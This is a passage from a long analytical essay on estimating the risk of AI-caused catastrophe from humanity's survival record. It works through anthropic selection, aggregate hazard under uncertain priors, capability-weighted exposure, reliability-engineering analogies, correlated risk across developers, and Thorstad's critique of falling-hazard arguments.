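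- as a development that takes a fixed length of time

In the first model, the limits change by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that reached the step would have reached it quickly, before they could go extinct. Their members would therefore find a short past, so a long past is still evidence of a low rate.

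In the second and third models, the bias becomes severe only when an early arrival is almost impossible. In the fourth model, if the step takes exactly 200,000 years, every observer finds a record at least that long, so those years provide no evidence about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. Modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied a lot.

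Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary even in the fourth model. The correction assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers, which discards most of the evidence. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original limits again. The practical difference is small, because other evidence also suggests a low extinction rate. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species faces an extinction rate of at most about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below both limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone, though somewhat above the 1 in 870,000 for the whole genus. Our ability to study those fossils hardly depends on how long other mammals lasted.

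The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Our ancestors did not face nuclear weapons or advanced AI, so we can't infer from their survival how dangerous these are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

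The same method gives very weak limits for AI because the record is so short. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be ten times less likely at a constant hazard of 7.7 percent a year than at a hazard near zero. The million-to-one standard would rule out only hazards above 46 percent a year. A conclusion that the hazard is below 1 percent a year therefore depends mostly on the prior.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

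The objection assumes that a catastrophe would leave nobody to observe it. That is true of extinction, but a permanent loss of human control might leave billions of people alive who could see that it had happened. People who find that humans are still in control have therefore learned something, because they could have found otherwise.

In the model from Ćirković and colleagues, the factor of 5.5 drops to 1.06 if humanity's chance of surviving the catastrophe is 90 percent instead of 10 percent. In the two-world example, suppose that half of all catastrophes would leave people alive and aware of what had happened. Even someone who accepts the objection, and so considers only histories with people in them after 30 years, would then have evidence about which world they are in. People alive at that point would have a 98.5 percent chance of finding no catastrophe in their past in the safer world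 and a 9.5 percent chance in the dangerous one. If they find none, the probability of the dangerous world falls to about 9 percent. If only one catastrophe in ten left people alive, it would still fall to 26 percent.

This assumes that people would notice if they lost control of AI. If they might not, an apparently clean record would be weaker evidence, whether or not one accepts the objection.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reports Michael Vassar's point that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so people in a world prone to such wars should expect to find one in their past. Smaller AI disasters and near misses would also leave witnesses, so their absence can be informative even if the absence of extinction is not.

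### Can survival show that a safety measure worked?

Survival does not show that a safety measure worked, even if it is evidence about the hazard, because people might have survived without the measure. If survival is not evidence about the hazard at all, it cannot be evidence that somebody reduced the hazard.

Suppose that people in the two-world example adopt a safety measure at the start. The measure is equally likely to halve the hazard in both worlds or to do nothing. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the probability of the dangerous world has fallen from 50 to 12 percent. The probability that the measure works has risen only from 50 to 54 percent, because humanity had a 97 percent chance of surviving in the safer world even if the measure did nothing.

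## Can the aggregate hazard fall while every possible world grows more dangerous?

So far we have assumed a constant hazard in each possible world, so the estimate could fall only through selection. But the hazard may grow as AI systems become more capable. If it rises in every possible world, it rises in ours, whichever one that is. The estimate can still fall if survival shifts belief towards the safer worlds fast enough to outweigh the rise in hazard within each world.

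### Growth against selection

Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, summarise the general rule in one line: "the change in the average equals the average change minus the variance." As a formula,

$$h'(t) = E[\lambda'(t) \mid \text{survival to } t] - \mathrm{Var}(\lambda(t) \mid \text{survival to } t).$$

The proof again uses the quotient rule. Each world still loses weight in proportion to its current hazard, which produces the variance term. The hazards now also change over time, which adds their average slope to the formula. If the hazards are constant, that slope is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

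The rule assumes very little about the hazards. Within a single world, the hazard can rise for a while and then fall. Vaupel and Zhang note that it may even change at random, as long as each possible path counts as a separate world. The aggregate hazard must fall if the hazard falls in every world, but it may still rise or fall if the hazard rises in every world.

Their example is a group of childless women, who leave the group when they have a first child. Half are married and have first children at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the rate for the unmarried half is 0.1. Both rates rise by 0.02 a year. The variance between the women's rates is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and subtracting it from the 0.02 rise shows that the rate for the whole group falls by 0.02 a year.

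The aggregate hazard can also fall in the two-world example, even if the hazard in each world grows by 3 percent a year, starting from 0.1 percent in the safer world and 10 percent in the dangerous one.

| Years survived | Safer world | Dangerous world | Aggregate hazard | Aggregate hazard if neither world changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10.0% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 13.5% | 3.34% | 2.78% |
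| 20 | 0.18% | 18.2% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| 30 | 0.25% | 24.6% | 0.44% | 0.58% |
| 40 | 0.33% | 33.2% | 0.35% | 0.29% |
| 50 | 0.45% | 44.8% | 0.45% | 0.17% |

By year 20 both worlds are 82 percent more dangerous than at the start, yet the estimate is 1.30 percent, the same as if the hazards had stayed constant. By year 30 it is lower than in the constant case. Growing hazards make the dangerous world even less likely to last, so survival makes that world improbable sooner. The estimate starts to rise after about year 37, when hardly any variance remains and it follows the rising hazard of the safer world.

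If all the hazards grow at the same proportional rate b, their average slope is b times the aggregate hazard. The aggregate hazard therefore falls whenever b is smaller than the variance of the hazards divided by their mean. In the two-world example, this threshold starts at 4.85 percent a year.

### Pooling parts that wear out

Engineers sometimes combine failure data from different kinds of components to get a larger sample. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) warn in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* that the combined data can show a falling failure rate even when the components are wearing out.

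In one of their examples, 70 percent of the units have a failure rate that rises with the square root of age, and the other 30 percent have a low, constant rate. The pooled rate starts to fall at about time 0.1, in the example's arbitrary units, when 51 percent of the ageing units are still running. Between then and time 0.3, the ageing units' failure rate climbs from about 10 to 18, while the pooled rate drops from 5.6 to 1.3. Someone who saw only the pooled rate might conclude that old units need less maintenance than new ones.

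The reversal can occur even with faster ageing. In another of their examples, 95 percent of the units have a failure rate that starts at 20 and grows exponentially, while the other 5 percent have a constant rate of 1. The pooled rate begins to fall almost immediately because the ageing units drop out before their failure rate has had time to grow much. Half of them fail before it has risen by even 4 percent.

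Gurland and Sethuraman compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within every subgroup but reverses when researchers combine the subgroups. They add that engineers usually cannot separate the populations in pooled failure data, so they may be unable to tell how much the mixing has affected the result.

### Exponential growth with a gamma prior

In both of those examples one group has a constant failure rate. The reversal can also happen when every hazard grows exponentially. Suppose that each world's hazard grows at rate b, and that the starting hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean a and squared coefficient of variation σ². A world that starts at λ has a cumulative hazard of λ(e^(bt) − 1)/b by time t, where a constant hazard would give λt. Putting this into the earlier gamma formula, and allowing for the growth of the hazards themselves, gives

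$$h(t) = \frac{a\,e^{bt}}{1 + \frac{\sigma^2 a}{b}\left(e^{bt} - 1\right)}.$$

As t grows, the aggregate hazard tends to b/σ². For a gamma distribution the variance is always σ² times the square of the mean, so the general slope formula gives h′ = bh − σ²h². The aggregate hazard therefore falls if it starts above b/σ², which requires σ²a > b. Gurland and Sethuraman derive an equivalent condition.

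If the mean starting hazard, a, is 5 percent a year, the hazard in every world grows by 10 percent a year, and σ² is 4, then σ²a is 20 percent. That is twice the growth rate, so the aggregate hazard falls towards 2.5 percent a year.

| Years survived | Hazard in a world that began at 5% | Average starting hazard of the worlds, given survival | Aggregate hazard | Chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
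| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 81% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 69% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 0.36% | 2.7% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 0.13% | 2.6% | 40% |

(A hazard rate of 100 percent a year does not mean certain death within the year. It leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a year if it stays at that level.)

After 20 years the estimate has almost halved, even though the hazard in every world has grown more than sevenfold and is still growing by 10 percent a year. Survivors now believe that their world started out very safe, with an initial hazard of about 0.36 percent on average.

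The outcome depends on the spread of the prior. With a σ² of 1, the aggregate would rise to 8.8 percent after 20 years and then approach 10 percent. With a σ² of 2, growth and selection cancel exactly, so the estimate would stay at 5 percent for ever even though every possible world kept growing more dangerous. Three people could therefore start with the same estimate, agree that the danger is growing by 10 percent a year, live through the same decades without a catastrophe, and disagree about whether the estimated hazard is rising, falling or constant.

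Human death rates follow a similar formula, but there growth far outweighs selection. Vaupel and Zhang fitted it to Japanese women from age 50 and found a σ² of 0.19, with individual death rates rising by 14 percent a year and the part that grows starting at 0.07 percent a year. The product σ²a is then about 0.013 percent, roughly a thousandth of the growth rate, so the population's death rate climbs for decades before it levels off. The aggregate can fall only when the starting hazard is high enough, or uncertain enough, for selection to outweigh growth.

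### What happens in the long run

Ord asks how fast hazards can grow before the Lindy effect disappears. He first lets the hazard in each world equal kt^β, where β is a known power and k is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. In the long run, the chance of survival falls in proportion to 1/t^(β+1), so the aggregate hazard is (β + 1)/t. Even if the hazard in every world grew with the cube of time, the aggregate hazard would eventually fall as 4/t.

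When he makes the hazards grow exponentially instead, the survival curve loses its heavy tail and the Lindy effect disappears. He suggests this may help explain why human lifespans don't show the effect.

This is consistent with the gamma example, in which hazards grow exponentially and the aggregate falls for ever. The aggregate in that example never drops below 2.5 percent, so civilisation's expected remaining lifetime can never exceed 40 years, however long it has already lasted. Almost all of the fall happens in the first few decades. After that the aggregate is nearly constant, which is what Ord means when he says the effect disappears.

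The gamma formula for any shared pattern of growth, which Finkelstein and Esaulova credit to Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, shows why the two kinds of growth differ. Let g(t) be the factor by which the hazards have grown since the start, and let G(t) be that factor added up over time. Then

$$\frac{1}{h(t)} = \frac{1}{a\,g(t)} + \sigma^2\,\frac{G(t)}{g(t)}.$$

The ratio G(t)/g(t) is past exposure, measured in years at today's level of danger. If hazards are constant, it equals t. If they grow with the cube of time, it is t/4, so a long past still amounts to a lot of exposure. If they grow exponentially at rate b, it never exceeds 1/b. At 10 percent a year, a century of survival amounts to just under ten years of exposure at the current hazard, and so do ten centuries. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio eventually shrinks and the aggregate hazard rises.

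### How much exposure AI development has provided

Suppose the hazard in every world is proportional to some measure of AI capability, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete, and that this measure doubles every four months. The growth rate b is then about 2.08 a year, so 1/b is 0.48 years. All AI development to date would give about as much exposure as half a year at today's hazard level.

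The result is sensitive to the doubling time, as the next table shows.

| Doubling time of the hazard | All past exposure, at today's level | Share of it from the past year | Next year's exposure compared with all past exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 months | 94% | 15 times as much |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 88% | 7 times as much |
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 75% | 3 times as much |
| 1 year | 17 months | 50% | The same |
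| 2 years | 35 months | 29% | 0.4 times as much |

A six-month doubling time is a common benchmark for growth in computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses it for a leading AI company's total computing power and notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about that fast between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

When Gott's rule counts calendar years, the estimate depends heavily on whether the clock starts in 1956 or with the release of ChatGPT. Weighting exposure by capability largely removes this dependence. If capability had doubled every four months throughout, more than 99.9 percent of all exposure would have come after ChatGPT's release, so the starting date would hardly matter, but very little exposure would remain with either date.

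The effect on beliefs is correspondingly small. Suppose the two worlds have hazards of 0.1 and 10 percent a year at today's level of capability, and someone considered them equally likely before AI development began. The history of AI without a catastrophe lowers the probability of the dangerous world only from 50 to 48.8 percent. Twenty years without a catastrophe at today's level of capability would lower it to 12 percent.

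Selection could hardly outpace growth this fast. For any prior, the variance divided by the mean is smaller than the highest hazard the prior gives any weight. The estimate can therefore fall only if some worlds have a current hazard above b, here 2.08 a year. In such a world, people who kept today's AI systems without building stronger ones could expect a catastrophe within about six months. Few people take that possibility seriously. With a gamma prior and a current mean of 5 percent a year, σ² would have to exceed 41. Someone with that prior would put about a 70 percent chance on a hazard below one in a million a year, and the mean would reach 5 percent only because of a small chance of very high hazards.

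Selection is more likely to lower the estimate when the hazard in each world grows slowly. In an illustrative simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology in general grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard grows in step with it until society starts to pay for more safety. If the hazard in both worlds of the two-world example grew at that rate, the estimate would fall from the start.

All these figures assume that hazard is proportional to capability, which nobody has tested. A longer task is not necessarily more dangerous, and the choice of capability measure is partly arbitrary. If the hazard grew with the square root of the measure, it would double every eight months, and past exposure would be twice as large. If AI systems posed no risk of catastrophe until they crossed a threshold they have not yet reached, past exposure would be zero, and the record would contain no evidence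 about what happens beyond the threshold.

Safety research could also slow the growth of the hazard. Gan models it as a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard. In the baseline scenario, safety research alone would halve the hazard about every eight months, so a hazard that would otherwise double every four months would double about every eight. That would be a real improvement, though the hazard would still be rising. Gan fits the pace of safety research to a judgement about how much a year's pause would help, so that pace is not a measurement either.

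### Risk per year and risk per step

Counting exposure in years, even years weighted by capability, covers state hazard but leaves out step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk. If all the risk is transition risk, a civilisation that stops developing new technology is safe, however long it keeps the technology it has.

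Gan combines the two in one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\lambda = \left[r(C) + k(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}\right]e^{-Q}.$$

C is capability and Q is the stock of safety knowledge. The term r(C) is the risk per month of living with systems at capability level C, and k(C) is the risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(C) by the speed of progress gives a risk per month.

Whether slowing AI development reduces the overall risk depends on how productive safety research is and how much of the danger is state risk. In Gan's scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, an AI company goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. Halving the share of its computing power that goes to capability research stretches this to about 22 months. People then spend longer at each level of capability, which adds state risk, but they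 pass through the same steps. The extra time also lets safety knowledge build up before each step, which lowers both state risk and the risk from the steps themselves.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of pure state risk, faster progress raises the yearly hazard if the next technologies are more dangerous, but it also shortens the time people spend with each one. Faster progress can therefore make the world look more dangerous to the people living in it while lowering the total risk. If each new technology instead carries a fixed risk regardless of pace, faster progress only makes the same risks arrive sooner.

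The distinction also changes how much survivors can learn. Suppose capability has doubled twelve times without a catastrophe. If every doubling carries the same unknown chance of catastrophe, those are twelve trials without a failure, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 14 chance of catastrophe at the next doubling. If the risk is instead proportional to the amount of capability gained, the next doubling adds as much exposure as all the previous growth combined, and a similarly uninformative prior gives a 1 in 2 chance. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because both priors give a lot of weight to extreme hazards. But the two estimates rely on the same history and differ by a factor of seven only because they define a unit of exposure differently.

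If companies paused, keeping their current systems in use and training nothing stronger, ten years without a catastrophe would be good evidence that state risk at that level was low. It would provide almost no evidence about the danger of the next step, because nobody would have taken it.

### What a clean record proves about the next system

Engineers who certify computer systems for aircraft and nuclear plants must decide how much to trust a system that has never failed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask how to show that software meets a limit such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assume the failure rate is constant but unknown, so for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing.

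That gives even odds of lasting as long again. Such an observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before concluding that it would probably run for another billion. The rule supports even less confidence when the hazard grows. If exposure doubles every four months, lasting "as long again" means lasting only four more months.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who starts with some confidence in the design. In one of their examples, a system must have a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a thousand-hour test. An observer who accepts the system on this evidence put that chance at 46 percent before the test. The test raised it to 50 percent, so nearly all the observer's confidence came from the prior.

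Ordinary software can improve through its failures. In one reported set of test data, nearly twelve times as much testing made a program run almost four times as long between failures. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers fix them first. This resembles selection in a population, except that removing a fault lowers the program's own hazard. The gains shrink as the remaining faults cause failures less often. Nobody could correct an AI system this way after a permanent catastrophe.

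Even a successful correction changes the system, so the earlier record becomes weaker evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse it might make the program. They see no way to regain high confidence except to run the altered program for a long time. In some large systems, another fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

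The record is even weaker evidence about a new product. Someone who relies on earlier products assumes that the new one belongs to the same population, but it may differ in a way that has never mattered before. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Even setting this problem aside, a good history justifies only limited confidence. If a development method has produced ten successful products in a row, and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh fails to meet the standard. They think even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because the products are unlikely to be similar enough.

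AI development makes these difficulties worse. When a company replaces its model every few months, no model builds a long record, and each replacement is more capable by design. The replacement may also have new users and tools, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure holds only for the environment in which engineers measured it. For conventional engineering, they propose instead making small changes and leaving each version in operation long enough to build a convincing record. A developer that followed this approach would have to slow down as its systems became more dangerous, since a higher standard of safety takes longer to demonstrate.

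Simulation partly overcomes the shortage of testing time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument. They stand by its basic message but acknowledge that cheap computing allows far more testing than was possible in the early 1990s. With enough simulated hours, the length of the test is no longer the main limit, and engineers have to worry about whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

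## Does a falling hazard keep cumulative risk below certainty?

Nobody knows the yearly hazard of AI development, and people who quote a single figure are usually giving an average over several possible hazards. The argument for near-certain catastrophe compounds a yearly hazard over a long period, but compounding an average gives the wrong cumulative risk.

### Why compounding an average overstates the risk

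In the two-world example, the average hazard starts at 5.05 percent a year, and compounding that rate for 30 years gives a 78 percent chance of catastrophe. But the 30-year chance is 3 percent in the safer world and 95 percent in the dangerous one, so someone who thinks the two equally likely should put the risk at 49 percent.

The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, as e^(−x) does, the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average point. For an unknown constant hazard λ,

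$$E\left[e^{-\lambda t}\right] \ge e^{-E[\lambda]\,t}.$$

The left side is the true chance of survival, and the right side is the chance you get by compounding the average hazard. They are equal only for someone who is certain of the hazard. The same holds for hazards that change over time, with each world's cumulative hazard in place of λt.

The reason is that a catastrophe can happen only once. The dangerous world has a cumulative hazard of 3 over the 30 years, so catastrophe is already very likely there. If its hazard were 20 percent a year instead of 10, the overall 30-year risk would rise only from 49 to 51 percent. The average hazard would nearly double, though, and compounding it over the 30 years would give a risk of 95 percent.

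The next table compares three people who all start with an estimate of 5.05 percent a year. The first is certain of it, the second has the two-world prior, and the third has a gamma prior with σ² equal to 1.

| Years | Known hazard | Two worlds | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 55% | 83% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 82% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |

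Over one year the error is negligible, and over a century it is the difference between near-certainty and roughly even odds.

Compounding the estimated hazard overstates the risk even after the estimate has been updated. After 20 quiet years, the person with the two-world prior puts the hazard at 1.30 percent a year. Compounding that figure for another 30 years gives a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, but the correct answer is 14 percent, because the person is still unsure which world they are in.

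### A hazard can fall for ever and still add up without limit

The last row of the table shows that the correction makes little difference in the very long run. If every world has a constant hazard above zero, the chance of survival tends to zero in each of them, so the average over the worlds also tends to zero, though uncertainty makes it fall more slowly.

For a gamma prior with mean m, the cumulative hazard is

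$$H(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\ln\left(1 + \sigma^2 m t\right).$$

A logarithm grows ever more slowly, but without limit. If m is 5 percent a year and σ² is 1, the cumulative hazard reaches 1 after 34 years, 2 after 128 years, 3 after about 380 years and 10 after about 440,000 years. The chance of surviving until it reaches 10 is less than 1 in 20,000. A known hazard of 5 percent a year would reach 10 in 200 years.

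Whether the cumulative hazard has a ceiling depends on how fast the hazard falls. For example, two hazards could both start at 5 percent a year and fall to 2.5 percent after 20 years. The first, the gamma estimate, takes another 40 years to halve again and another 80 to halve a third time. The second keeps halving every 20 years.

| Years | Gamma: hazard | Gamma: chance of surviving this long | Halving every 20 years: hazard | Halving every 20 years: chance of surviving this long |
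|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 50% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 60 | 1.25% | 25% | 0.63% | 28% |
| 140 | 0.63% | 12.5% | 0.04% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 2% | Almost zero | 24% |

In the gamma case, the chance of survival halves every time the hazard does, so both approach zero together. In the other case, each halving of the hazard also halves the hazard still to accumulate, so the cumulative hazard never exceeds 1.44 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 24 percent. After 20 years, an observer who had seen both curves could hardly have told them apart.

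To keep cumulative risk below certainty, a hazard must fall faster than roughly 1/t, where t is time. A hazard proportional to 1/t adds up without limit, while the total for one proportional to 1/t² stays finite. If belief is spread smoothly over constant hazards down to zero, the estimated hazard falls like a multiple of 1/t, which is just too slow whatever the multiple.

Even if a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, it need not happen soon. With this gamma prior, a catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1, but the expected wait is infinite. Hazards very close to zero are unlikely under the prior, but they imply waits long enough to make the average infinite.

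### Where a ceiling comes from

As time goes on without limit, the chance of survival tends to

$$S(\infty) = \sum_i P(\text{world } i)\,e^{-H_i(\infty)},$$

where P is the prior probability of a world and H_i(∞) is that world's cumulative hazard over the whole future. A world whose cumulative hazard is infinite contributes nothing to the sum. Cumulative risk therefore stays below certainty only if the prior gives some weight to worlds whose own cumulative hazard is finite. For a single known path of the hazard, this reduces to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for civilisation to have some chance of lasting indefinitely.

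Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to a world with no hazard and divides the rest among worlds with constant hazards above zero. Their estimate of cumulative risk can never exceed 90 percent. If the 10 percent goes instead to a world where the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and halves every 20 years, the limit rises to 97.6 percent.

The 90 percent ceiling describes a state of belief. Cumulative risk doesn't level off at 90 percent in any of the possible worlds. It stays at zero in one and rises to certainty in all the others. People who accept the figure believe there is a one-in-ten chance that they live in the world where the risk stays at zero.

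A few decades without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about whether cumulative risk has a ceiling below certainty. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.1 percent a year in one world, and starts at 0.1 percent but halves every 50 years in another. The chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is 97.0 percent in the first world and 97.6 percent in the second. Over 5,000 years, the chances are 0.7 percent and 93 percent. Until the record is much longer, anyone who thinks one of these worlds is more likely than the other needs a reason other than survival.

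### Adding developers and averaging worlds

The hazard discussed so far is for civilisation as a whole, but several companies develop advanced AI, and any of them could cause a catastrophe. Humanity survives only if none of them does, so their hazards add up. Survival probabilities across possible worlds have to be averaged instead, because only one of those worlds is actual.

Suppose there are five developers, each with an average hazard of 1 percent a year, and consider the next 50 years. If everyone knows the rates, the total is 5 percent a year and the cumulative hazard is 2.5, which gives a 92 percent chance of catastrophe. (Averaging the five hazards instead of adding them would give 1 percent a year and a risk of 39 percent, as if four of the developers did not exist.)

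Now suppose nobody knows the rates, and each developer's hazard has an exponential prior with a mean of 1 percent, which is a gamma prior with σ² equal to 1. If the five hazards are independent, each developer has a 1/(1 + 0.5), or two in three, chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years. The chance that all five do is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, so the risk is 87 percent.

If instead one unknown factor determines all five hazards, they are all high or all low. The total has a mean of 5 percent a year and the same relative spread as a single developer's hazard. The chance of survival is 1/(1 + 2.5), or 29 percent, and the risk is 71 percent.

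| What people know about the five hazards | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years | Total hazard per year after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rates | 92% | 5.0% |
| Only the average, with unrelated rates | 87% | 3.3% |
| Only the average, with one shared unknown | 71% | 1.4% |

Unrelated uncertainties about different developers partly cancel, since a developer who is more dangerous than expected is likely to be offset by another who is less so. With five developers, σ² for the total is a fifth of what it is for one. With a hundred smaller developers and the same total, the risk would be 91.5 percent, almost the same as with known rates. Uncertainty that all the developers share does not cancel in this way, however many there are.

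The difficulty of alignment is mostly a shared unknown. All five developers are safer than they look if the training methods they have in common reliably produce systems with acceptable goals, and more dangerous if those methods fail in some hidden way. One developer's clean record is therefore evidence about the others, which is why the estimate in the last row falls furthest. Security and caution differ between companies, so the actual uncertainty is partly shared and partly specific to each developer. One simple model multiplies a shared factor for difficulty by a separate factor for each developer's carelessness. With exponential priors on all the factors and the same average hazards, the 50-year risk is 68 percent, slightly lower than with the shared unknown alone because the separate factors add uncertainty.

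Reliability engineers face a similar problem when a machine's parts share an environment. In *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, Lindley and Singpurwalla object to the usual assumption that components fail independently, because a harsh environment makes all of them more likely to fail early. Currit and Singpurwalla compare the reliability of such systems with the figure engineers would get by assuming independence, when the parts operate in conditions different from those of the test bench.

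Correlation between failures makes a system less reliable if it needs only one part to work, because the backups tend to fail together. The four layers of protection in the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues back one another up, so correlation raised the risk from about 6 to 33 percent. But correlation makes a system more reliable if it needs every part to work. This is the case with developers, where a single failure is enough for catastrophe, so correlation between their failures lowers the risk.

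The same distinction affects proposed limits on risk. Under the AI Futures Project's suggested cap, if three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe is 42 percent. That figure assumes the outside assessors have measured the hazard correctly. If 1 percent is only their average estimate, and the true rates all depend on one unknown with an exponential prior, the chance is 35 percent.

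### Thorstad's demand for a mechanism

Cumulative risk can stay below certainty only if there are worlds in which the hazard really falls, and falls quickly. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad points out that people who consider the present dangerous usually blame new technology. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to describe a mechanism strong enough to reverse that trend.

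One possible reason for the hazard to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks for details and examines one suggestion, that nations might unite and so give more weight to risks to everyone. A country with 5 percent of the world's population would then act for a group twenty times as large, so the risk would matter at most twenty times more to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15 percent, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase is orders of magnitude too small.

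He takes more seriously the economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he has several objections to the 2020 version of it by Leopold Aschenbrenner:

- It treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about AI or engineered diseases mostly fear the technology itself.
- Safety technology can be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.
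- It assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although countries have reason to leave the cost of global safety to one another.

In the later version with Trammell, the hazard depends on technology, which at least partly addresses the first objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that when risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing safety solutions sooner.

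In the original model, the hazard is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is consumption output, H is safety output, and ε and β are constants. A further problem, raised in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the prospects for long-run survival depend heavily on ε and β, and there is little evidence about either.

Suppose the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and both outputs grow by 2 percent a year. If β equals ε, the hazard never changes and catastrophe is eventually certain. If β exceeds ε by 0.5, the hazard falls by 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard approaches 5, and civilisation has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. If β exceeds ε by 1, that chance is 8 percent. So even if the mechanism works as described, the limit on cumulative risk may be very close to certainty.

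### The reply from uncertainty

The best-known reply to models with a constant hazard predates Thorstad's papers on the subject. *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (Dickens, 2020) gave the example of a 50 percent risk of extinction per century, under which humanity would last two centuries on average. The researcher Carl Shulman commented on the essay that this gives humanity a chance of about 1 in 10^3000 of surviving for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. He called that absurd and attributed it to modelling "as though you have infinite certainty in a constant hazard rate". Dickens answered that the passage was only an example, and that his case for working on long-term risk could also hold with a declining hazard.

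Shulman's comment contains two separate points. One is that, by Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about the risk per century raises the expected chance of long-run survival. Laplace's prior treats every risk per century from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so the average is 50 percent, the same as in Dickens' example. Under this prior, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is 1 in 10,001, about 3,000 orders of magnitude higher than if the risk were fixed at 50 percent. That chance still tends to zero as the number of centuries grows.

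He also argues that people should give reasonable credence to a future in which civilisation reaches a stable state of low risk, and that this limits total risk. He illustrates this with Toby Ord's estimates of a one-in-six risk this century and another one in six over the rest of history. Together these put total risk at about 31 percent, however long the future is.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a credence of 5 or 10 percent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as settlement in space or a single benevolent world power. Taken literally, that caps cumulative risk at 90 to 95 percent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that very advanced AI might all but eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years, and that the odds of this are not trivial.

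Thorstad thinks these replies go too quickly from naming a possibility to assigning it a probability. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he warns that a change in cumulative risk that sounds small can imply a huge change in the hazard. If the risk per century is constant, it must be below 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years. Many estimates of the risk this century are around 15 to 20 percent.

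Someone who divides their credence among worlds with different levels of risk needs no opinion on how to bring the risk down from 20 percent. If they give one chance in ten million to a world with a risk of one in ten million per century, they should put the chance of surviving ten million centuries at 1 in 27 million or more. But they need a reason for that credence, and Thorstad's criticism concerns whether they have one. In the comments under *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (2023), a repost from Thorstad's blog, Joe Benton gave substantial probability to a short dangerous period followed by a long safe one. Thorstad replied to a similar comment that "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument".

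He developed the point in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The hopeful scenario typically combines four claims: that the risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that the drop will be by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that the risk will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. Countless other detailed stories are incompatible with this one, and the probabilities of them all cannot add up to more than 1. He argues that a detailed story should therefore start with a very low probability, and that its supporters need evidence to raise it.

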